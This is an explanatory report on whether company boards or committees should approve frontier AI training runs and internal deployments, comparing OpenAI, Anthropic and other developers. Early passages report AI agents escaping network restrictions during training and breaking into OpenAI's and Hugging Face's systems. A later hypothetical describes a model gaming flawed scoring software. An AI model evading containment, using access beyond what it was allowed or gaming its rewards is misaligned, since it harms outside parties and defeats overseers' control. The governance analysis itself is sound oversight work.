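# Board approval before high-risk AI development steps: large training runs and internal deployment

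## What an approval gate is and which steps it could cover

An approval gate is a point in a project where work must stop until a named person or body approves the next step. In AI companies, the candidates for a gate are steps that are hard to reverse or hard to see from outside, such as starting a very large training run or letting staff and automated systems use a new model before the public can. Under board oversight alone, directors receive reports about such steps and can question or correct the managers who take them, but the work does not wait for the directors' consent.

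*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a task through many actions of their own) got around network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and tests. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its response in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it was holding back its largest planned run of that kind until smaller runs and tests gave more evidence that the model behaved as intended. The company restarted the held run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The August post described the evidence OpenAI wanted but did not name a person or body whose approval would end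 the hold. Debates about approval gates are about who should have that authority.

### One model from plan to release

Suppose a company already sells one model and wants a better one, called M here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, divides the development of such a model into six overlapping and often repeated stages, from collecting data to monitoring after release. The decisions that matter for an approval gate don't line up exactly with these stages.

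Before training starts, M consists of a budget, a dataset and a reservation for computer chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the survey. If the company intends M to match or surpass the most capable existing models, it is planning a frontier training run. Cancelling costs little at this point, but it becomes more expensive as the company signs contracts for chips and power and promises customers a date.

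Pre-training comes next. The company feeds M billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts M's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers measure the work in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and sometimes in effective compute, which adjusts the count for better methods, so that a twofold gain in efficiency counts as twice the compute. The company can halt pre-training and delete the result, but any refusal from this point writes off the money already spent, which gives the company a new reason to carry on. It also now has a set of files that a thief could copy.

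After pre-training, the company trains M with reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run the model acts, software scores its actions, and the training process adjusts the weights towards higher scores. Since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from training after the pre-training stage and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a gate only before pre-training would miss much of what makes M powerful. An RL run may also give the model tools, such as the means to run code. If M picks up a bad habit, engineers can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier weights, but that would not undo a break-in at another company. The events at Hugging Face happened before anybody had released the models involved.

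Next, a few dozen employees start using M. This is already internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This period can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. The version that staff use may also differ from the one that customers later get. Researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. An internal model could also have permission to read the company's code, change it and run the result, though the paper raised this only as a possibility because outsiders had no public evidence either way. At this stage the company can withdraw M in an afternoon, but that would not reverse changes M had already made or retrieve anything it had passed on.

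Wide internal use is harder to reverse because people come to depend on it. Fortune (2026) reported that several internal teams at OpenAI had stopped holding office hours for researchers' technical problems because agents now handled much of that work. If OpenAI switched the agents off, people would have to take that work back. If M has also written code for the systems that will train its successor, that code stays in place after M is withdrawn. Outsiders can see little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts public products, whose visible failures often push companies to improve them, with internal use, which produces no such signals.

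The last step is release. If the company offers M through its own website or programming interface, it keeps the weights and can shut off access, but if it publishes the weights for download, it has no practical way to recall the copies. Most legal duties begin at release, according to the same paper on regulatory gaps, and by then earlier decisions have already fixed what M can do.

Later development steps are not always more dangerous than earlier ones. A badly contained reinforcement learning run can do more irreversible damage than a month of cautious use by thirty employees. Where to put a gate therefore depends on what each step could make impossible to undo, and a step's timing in the project is a poor guide to that.

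Companies set out most of their own rules for these steps in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies describing the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these policies as they stood in March 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability (at helping to make biological weapons, for instance) that call for stronger safeguards. Eight gave conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and seven gave conditions for halting development. Some policies also refer to risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company accepts. Coverage of internal use is less consistent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies to models that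 the company has deployed externally and covers internal ones only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

A company can write a safety case to argue that its safeguards are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, a practice that AI has borrowed from older safety-critical industries. Even when a framework sets the tests and a safety case presents the evidence, it may be unclear who approves the run. OpenAI promised in September 2026 to slow or stop work that would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", which requires someone to decide when a risk has become unacceptable.

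### Directors, managers and committees

In the traditional company structure described in the law-book chapter *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, shareholders choose the board of directors. The board sets policy, appoints the chief executive and other officers, and oversees their work. These officers, known as the management, run the company day to day. In an AI company, they and their staff plan the training runs.

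Many American companies, including OpenAI's business, are organised under Delaware law. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provides that a company's affairs are managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The directors may therefore make a decision themselves or direct other people who make it, and the statute does not reserve any technical step, such as a training run, for the board. It also leaves officers' duties to the bylaws or a board resolution, so a board could create an approval gate by writing it into the chief executive's job, with no change in the law. Corporate law already imposes gates on some major transactions, which need stockholders' consent as well as the board's approval, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide.

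A board committee consists of one or more directors and can exercise the board's full powers within limits the board sets, except on a few matters such as changing the bylaws. It decides by majority at a meeting, or without a meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically, so a committee of three could legally approve a run within an hour. The directors' lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, and those officers may be the people who want the run to go ahead. A committee can therefore satisfy the law by approving a run on the basis of a good summary, even if it has judged very little for itself.

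OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, this is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. This form gives directors room to refuse a profitable step, but gives outsiders almost no way to make them refuse. Directors owe no legal duty to the people who are meant to benefit, and only shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over the balance. An informed director with no conflict of interest meets the standard unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. OpenAI has accepted a stricter rule for safety and security matters. The California Attorney General's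 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state did not object to the company's restructuring, requires directors to consider only the company's mission on these matters, and not shareholders' financial interests. Even this rule does not specify which decisions must go to the board.

### From being told to having to consent

A body's power over a step can range from a right to be told, to a right to be consulted before the decision, to a power to reverse the decision, to a right of prior consent, which means the step cannot begin until the body agrees. Suppose M's big RL run is due to start on a Monday and last six weeks, and the body is a board committee.

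If the committee only has to be notified, the chief scientist approves the run and the members read about it, perhaps on the Friday before it starts or perhaps in the papers for the next quarterly meeting. They can ask why the test environment has a network connection, but M's training continues while they ask. Much of the new regulation also works by notification, but to public officials. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the private periodic reports that developers must file, or will soon have to file, under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

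Under consultation, managers and the committee have the same conversation the week before the step. Managers send the committee the plan, the test results for the current version of M and a description of the containment. The committee sends back advice, which the managers may overrule. The value of the advice depends on when it comes and whether anyone must answer it, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of whether decision-makers accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. They also foresee that a company could defeat the purpose of this record by logging an objection after the decision, so that the file shows dissent that had no chance to change anything.

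If the committee has a power to reverse, managers start the run on Monday on their own authority, and the committee can order a halt on any day of the six weeks. This power requires live information and works best when held by people who work closely with the systems. In August 2026 OpenAI described monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after worrying activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board committee can be available around the clock to respond that quickly. Reversal also fails if people see a signal and misread it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but only an audit in July revealed its wider significance.

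Under a true approval gate, a training run cannot start until the committee, or a person it has named, records its approval, so silence blocks the run. Until then, the chips sit idle or do other work. The committee needs an agreed package of evidence, a deadline for its answer, and a definition of what it is approving. Someone must also settle in advance whether the approval still applies if the run changes, for example if engineers add internet access in the third week. Waiting is expensive, and a committee that has approved twenty runs in a row may stop reading the papers. A director who approved a run also shares responsibility for the outcome, and may judge it less objectively afterwards.

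A hybrid of reversal and consent requires managers to give notice a few days ahead, and the run starts unless the committee objects. The committee can refuse before the run starts, but an overworked or poorly informed committee lets the run go ahead by doing nothing.

Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that control over an irreversible decision exists only where someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. They do not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. The argument is sound to the extent that the decision is irreversible. If M trains in a sealed environment and the worst outcome is a bad checkpoint, the power to halt the run quickly protects nearly as well as prior consent and is less burdensome. If M might reach other people's systems, halting the run does not repair any harm already done.

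Real arrangements combine these powers. Under the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI, the state gets 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit that controls the company consents to a change of control. The company needs that nonprofit's prior written approval to alter its mission or sell itself, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt releases. Knowing whether a company "has a gate" is therefore much less useful than knowing who holds which power over which step.

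### Three answers to who should hold the gate

In one view, a committee of the board holds the power of approval and can refuse a step that managers have strong incentives to take. In another, executives decide, since they know the work and can act within minutes, while directors review their decisions and replace them if they decide badly. In the third, someone outside the company holds the power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent supervisor who does not report to the chief executive and who could stop, among other things, any training run above a stated amount of compute.

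All three views keep humans in charge, as does current practice. OpenAI told Fortune that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. The views differ on which people should decide, and part of the disagreement is factual. It is unclear whether training and internal use have a definite point at which work can wait, and whether directors hear enough to judge a run that took specialists months to plan. Nobody has settled how much evidence should justify approval or how large a run should require it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an identifiable person to be responsible for every consequential decision, because a committee's majority vote tends to obscure who is responsible. They raise a problem for all three views as well. A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so refusing approval may badly hurt the company without making the world any safer.

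## The case for giving a board committee the power to say no

The argument for a board veto begins with managers' incentives to move quickly. Releasing a model early attracts customers and raises the company's valuation, while managers gain little from holding a model back because nobody can count the accidents that a delay prevented. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI, wrote after quitting that the company worked in "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither Robinson, a departing critic, nor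 Bonta, a plaintiff, is impartial, and neither shows how OpenAI pays its managers. Still, the argument assumes only that managers want to win, not that they act in bad faith.

Much of the harm can fall on people who had no say in the decision. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets. A court can make OpenAI pay some of the cost, and California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, along with restitution and any profits from the conduct. The fixed penalty is tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though the profits OpenAI might have to give up may not be. OpenAI would pay either sum after the harm, and a manager who expects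 to be first with a much better model may think the price is worth paying.

Someone inside the company could refuse the step beforehand, but most people there work for the chief executive. At OpenAI, a group of specialists called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can decide without the group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A chief executive can also replace a safety officer who keeps objecting, but can't replace the board, which has the power to dismiss the chief executive.

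The best reason for adding an approval gate to ordinary board oversight seems to be that it lets directors refuse a single step without dismissing the chief executive. They can already dismiss him, but that is a crude way to settle a disagreement over one decision. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he soon returned. Directors are unlikely to start another such crisis over whether one training run should wait two weeks. A committee also has an advantage over the full board, because the chief executive often sits on the board but can be left off the committee.

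### What experts endorsed in 2023

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements, 20 of which were optional, so some received fewer answers.

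| Statement | People who rated it | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% |
| Increase the compute of the largest training runs only gradually | 51 | 80.4% | 3.9% |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 36 | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% |

The survey defined a board risk committee as a permanent committee of directors that "oversees the lab's risk management practices". The 30 people who agreed with it therefore endorsed board oversight, but not a veto. The statement on internal deployment was that companies should assess the risks before using a model themselves. It included no requirement to get anyone's consent. Of the 50 statements, the closest to an approval requirement was that at least two people should make critical decisions in development and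 deployment. Of the 38 people who rated it, 84.2 percent agreed.

Besides the committee, Schuett and colleagues recommended a chief risk officer and an internal audit team that would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management. Directors would then hear about risks from someone other than the people running the project. In 2023 the researchers found no public evidence that the leading companies had any of these offices. A committee with a veto goes further than they recommended, but it would depend on getting the same information.

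Respondents from AI companies supported the committee more than academics did (an average of 1.61 against 1.00, on a scale from −2 to 2) and supported pausing dangerous development less (1.36 against 1.91). The groups were small, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them on any single statement, but company staff may prefer directors who monitor development to rules that stop it.

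The high levels of agreement also deserve some caution. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. They did not ask people for their reasons or say when a company should adopt each practice, and they chose the experts themselves, probably favouring people they knew. The survey is good evidence that a board committee was a mainstream idea in 2023, a year before OpenAI set one up, but it can't establish what such a committee should be able to refuse.

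### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024. Altman was at first a member but stepped down the same year, which observers saw as giving the committee more independence, according to O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

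In November 2025 the committee had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. He left the company in 2021 and later founded a research centre on AI alignment.

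Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour that outsiders could verify. His appointment gives the committee a member who has the technical knowledge to question a training plan and has publicly stated a reason to do so.

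Christiano's appointment also met a deadline. In their October 2025 agreements with OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026. Christiano became the second about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the agreements. The nonprofit's other nine directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board.

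This overlap weakens the argument from dismissal. The committee cannot dismiss Altman. The nonprofit's board appoints and can remove the company's directors, who oversee the chief executive. In a serious conflict, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four of the nine directors who sit on both boards to form a majority of the nonprofit's board.

Some of these directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI presents as customers on its website. These ties mean that a board seat alone doesn't guarantee independence from the company's commercial plans, though they don't prove that either director would vote to move quickly.

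### The October 2025 agreements

When OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, it needed the two attorneys general not to object. Four clauses of its agreement with the California Attorney General concern the committee.

Clause 8 allows directors, including the committee's members, to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This rules out investors' expectations as a reason for haste, but not competition with rivals. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so a director may still approve a risky step in the belief that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds it before a less careful rival does.

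Clause 8 also covers directors and committee members, but not executives. If OpenAI's chief scientist approves a training run alone, the limit does not apply, because no director made the decision. Requiring board approval would therefore matter more at OpenAI than at an ordinary company, because it would move the decision from people who are allowed to consider profit to people who are not.

Under clause 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and keeps the authority it received in September 2024, which includes "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" that OpenAI follows when it develops and deploys models. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. They need a contract because a committee of one corporation has no automatic authority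 over the managers of another. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it.

Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they receive. The clause does not guarantee the committee's other members this access, and they may sit on both boards. Directors who sit on both must take yearly training on the duties of each role, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

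Clause 11 lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee can therefore refuse a model that has passed every test if the tests missed something or the thresholds were too generous. Without this power, it could check only whether managers had followed the company's rules.

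Delaware's commitments largely match California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker" and lists its power to halt releases, but does not mention an approval right. The intended beneficiaries of a public benefit corporation cannot sue. Delaware's attorney general partly fills this gap because she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

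The states have little say over the committee's future. OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause does not require the state's consent. Neither side can end the agreement alone, however, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes about it. California filed its November 2026 lawsuit against the company and the nonprofit in the same court. Xinhua lists the grounds as unfair business practices and public nuisance, not breach of the 2025 agreement. Still, the suit against the nonprofit shows that a body with the power to refuse a step may be held responsible for allowing it.

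### Whether the power reaches training and internal use

Clause 9 covers "model development and deployment", while clause 11 mentions only halting releases. Suppose M, the model followed from plan to release above, belongs to OpenAI and its large reinforcement learning run is due to start on Monday. The agreement could be read as requiring the committee to approve the run or as not requiring it.

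On a broad reading, the committee's approval right covers the training run. Training is part of development, and a run that gives a model tools and a possible route to the internet is clearly an action relating to safety and security. "Deployment" includes use by staff as well as by customers, so the right would also apply when staff start to use M.

On a narrow reading, the committee approves procedures rather than individual runs. The approval right covers safety and security actions "as described above", and the earlier text of clause 9 describes the oversight of processes and practices. The committee might approve a method for isolating training environments once, and managers could then start twenty runs under it without asking again. The right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed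 the authority his committee already had, and gave the example of asking for releases to be delayed.

Under Clause 11, the committee could also order OpenAI to cut the network connection in M's training environment, because the clause does not limit such measures to models about to be released. It is less clear that the committee could forbid the run altogether. "Up to and including" a halted release may describe the strongest measure available, or only the strongest one the drafters thought of. A power to order measures also does not require managers to ask before they start a run, so the committee could use it only if it knew about the run.

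OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, describes another kind of power. Stelling and colleagues quote it as giving the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions, while the board may reverse a decision where necessary. This does not require OpenAI to get the board's consent beforehand. The framework dates from April 2025, before the agreements, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not updated it by September 2026 to include the committee's new powers.

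The broad reading fits the purpose of the agreements better, since many of the choices that affect safety come before a release. The committee's power over releases is documented, but its power over earlier steps is disputed because the text does not clearly require managers to wait for the committee before they train a model or use it internally. OpenAI could end the uncertainty by publishing the contract and the 2024 consent, as Not For Private Gain has asked.

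### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter. In November 2025 he declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In 2026 he testified at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback.

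The informal delays may be better evidence of an approval gate than the formal ones. Work does not wait for directors who only oversee it, so if a request for data delayed a model, the model was waiting for the committee's review. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report, also says that the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra, its flagship of September 2026. OpenAI therefore appears to have a working approval gate for releases.

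In his published remarks, Kolter does not identify the models, the risks that worried the committee, or how long either delay lasted. The company might have postponed the models anyway. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has never refused them anything they badly wanted. Kolter was also describing his own committee, in a case about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so he had some reason to present the committee as active.

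The testimony gives no example of the committee stopping a training run or an internal deployment. This gap is important because a review at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack, though OpenAI has said that the committee oversees the company's investigation of it. What the company tells the committee's part-time members is a separate problem.

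The obvious place for OpenAI to explain all this is the report on progress towards its mission, which Clause 17 of its agreement with the California Attorney General requires it to publish at least once a year. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to disclose when and why the committee had delayed models, and how the company interprets "safety and security". The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by late 2026.

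### How many companies have such a body

Few other AI companies promise anything similar. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent on oversight by a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent because its board receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards but has no designated risk committee. The other nine companies scored 10 percent or less.

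Most of the twelve companies have a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten scored at least 50 percent on this criterion, the strongest part of their decision-making rules. Stelling and colleagues found that chief executives usually kept substantial discretion in these decisions and that boards challenged them too little. So the companies have been more willing to write down how managers decide than to let directors overrule them.

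The two top scores also cover different powers. Naver's framework has "the board (or the risk management committee)" make the final decision on a model's risks. On the published wording alone, that comes close to an approval gate. OpenAI's framework is further from one, letting the board review decisions and reverse them where necessary. The scores therefore measure whether directors have a serious role, but they are a poor guide to how many companies need directors' consent before work proceeds.

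Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. Kolter's testimony, for example, suggests that OpenAI's committee does more before a release than the framework requires. Naver's board, by contrast, may be a weaker check than its formal power implies. Its directors make the final decision on a model, but Naver scored only 10 percent on reporting risks to senior managers and the board, and zero on internal audit. Its framework therefore does little to ensure that directors learn what they need to know before they decide.

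## The case for executives deciding while the board reviews

Most companies with published safety frameworks let executives decide whether a training run or deployment goes ahead, and give directors a smaller role or none. The case for this arrangement is that only executives know enough to decide in time, and that directors can judge a decision more strictly if they had no part in it. This argument doesn't assume that executives are neutral.

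### What a vote would ask of directors

Directors usually work part-time and meet a few times a year, while a training run can change from day to day. Suppose a board committee approves the large reinforcement learning run for M on a Monday. By Thursday, engineers find that M is earning high scores by exploiting a fault in the scoring software, so they rewrite the software and give M a new tool. If the committee approved a description of the run loose enough to allow such changes, the engineers are still making the important decisions. If it insists on approving each change, its members must follow the work almost daily, which is a manager's job. A quick electronic vote would not help, because the members would still have to understand each change.

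The tests used to judge a model also change quickly. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in October 2024, it stopped specifying in advance which tests it would use. Its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was less practical, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In the policy's first year, staff had replaced some placeholder tests named in the text with better ones. Anthropic (2026) lists this among the instances where it fell short of the letter of its own rules, because the text could be read as requiring a policy update first. This experience is a good reason not to ask directors to approve tests, but a weaker reason not to ask them to approve a training run, since a director can find the results unconvincing without having chosen the tests.

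Another argument for letting executives decide is that the board can then review the decision independently. If the chief scientist approves M's run and M breaks into another company's systems, the directors can investigate, discipline the people responsible and change the rules. If the directors approved the run themselves, they would be investigating their own judgment. Only shareholders, courts and regulators are above them, and they act slowly and know less. This problem is serious if the full board approves every step, but less serious if a small committee approves a few steps a year, because the other directors can review the committee's decisions. Boards are also still expected to notice when a merger they approved has gone wrong.

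Finally, responsibility is clearest when one named executive decides. An executive who alone approved a run can't later blame a board vote, so she has good reason to ask for another week of tests if the results look odd. If the board has a veto, she may submit a plan she doubts and rely on the directors to find any flaws, while they assume she wouldn't have submitted it if she had doubts. But clear responsibility only improves decisions if the executive expects the board to hold her accountable for bad ones.

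### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's policy sets out such an arrangement. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report covers all the models the company has released, as well as models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, including any that carry out large-scale research without human help.

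Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may follow from it. After approving the report, they promptly send it, their decisions and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

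The RSO must also approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions" based on the risk assessments. Anthropic therefore has a named person who must approve some individual steps, but that person is an employee. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree, so responsibility is less clear than people who argue for a single decision-maker assume.

The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the risk that its models add to what other companies' models already pose. If this comparison plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. A smaller role doesn't require their approval. But if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and uses the comparison as even part of its justification, the report must describe competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits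 of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

| Matter | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve it | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Approve it | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose it | Approves it | Gives advice |
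| Choice of outside reviewers | No separate role in the policy | Gives advice | Must approve |

Requiring consent for the marginal-risk case makes sense, because the argument that a rival will build the same thing anyway can justify almost any step, and it appeals most to people who are trying to beat that rival. But executives have considerable control over whether the requirement applies. Their staff write the report, and the RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", which would presumably include whether a comparison with competitors played a major or minor role. The board could object after receiving the report, but the two executives would already have approved it.

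The consent also covers a periodic report, not a particular training run. Between reports, Anthropic must publish separate analyses of some individual models, for example within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The approval procedure mentions only Risk Reports, so it could be read literally to mean that these analyses never need the board's approval, even if they rely heavily on marginal risk.

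Before 2026 the chief executive and the RSO also made the decision and informed the board, but they judged it against a public commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, on the ground that pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote had always allowed exceptions. Even so, directors could compare an executive decision with a stated standard. The new policy gives the board a right of consent in one situation, but it makes ordinary reviews more difficult, because directors now receive a judgment that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is much harder to prove wrong.

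The board's strongest power is over the policy itself, which can't change without its approval. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If the board approved each one, as the current text requires, it considered and approved a document about technical risk roughly once a month. That weakens the claim that directors meet too rarely to approve anything, though several of the revisions were minor and no chips sat idle while the board decided.

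### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust gained three powers on 29 April 2026, when version 3.2 of the policy took effect. It can require an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, and it receives regular briefings on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards. Versions 3.3 and 3.4 did not add to these powers.

An outside review could give trustees an opinion that does not come from the executives whose decision they are judging, but trustees who must approve a report that relies on marginal risk could have to decide before the reviewers have answered. Under Anthropic's current procedure, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and the company asks for their public comments within 30 days. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust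 begin theirs, but it has not promised to.

The trust's greatest power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, began the process of selling shares to the public. Under the planned structure, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It is meant to have five independent trustees. The trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If trustees thought he had approved a reckless training run, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace enough of them to form a majority that would. This could change the company's course over some months, but probably too slowly to stop a six-week run.

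Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold, through a company of their own, 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. These arrangements matter to the case for executive decisions because a review has force only if the reviewers can impose consequences. At Anthropic they can do so only slowly, and the founders may be able to block them.

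The board also has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report does not describe the committee's powers, and version 3.4 of the policy refers only to the board as a whole.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

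The frameworks that other developers published in 2025 also kept the decision inside management, although companies revise these texts often and the details may have changed. At Google DeepMind, when tests showed that a model was approaching a dangerous level of ability, a response plan went for approval to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council. A council has more kinds of expertise than one executive, but it spreads responsibility much as a board committee does, without the committee's independence from management.

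At Meta, reviewers assessed the risk that remained after safeguards, and a leadership team could then ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model for development or release. This was a real approval requirement, but managers made the decision. xAI assigned "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and loss of control. It is clear under this arrangement who is to blame if a danger is neglected, but less clear who can stop a training run whose dangers fall under several owners. None of the three frameworks required directors' consent before a training run.

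### The White House Accord

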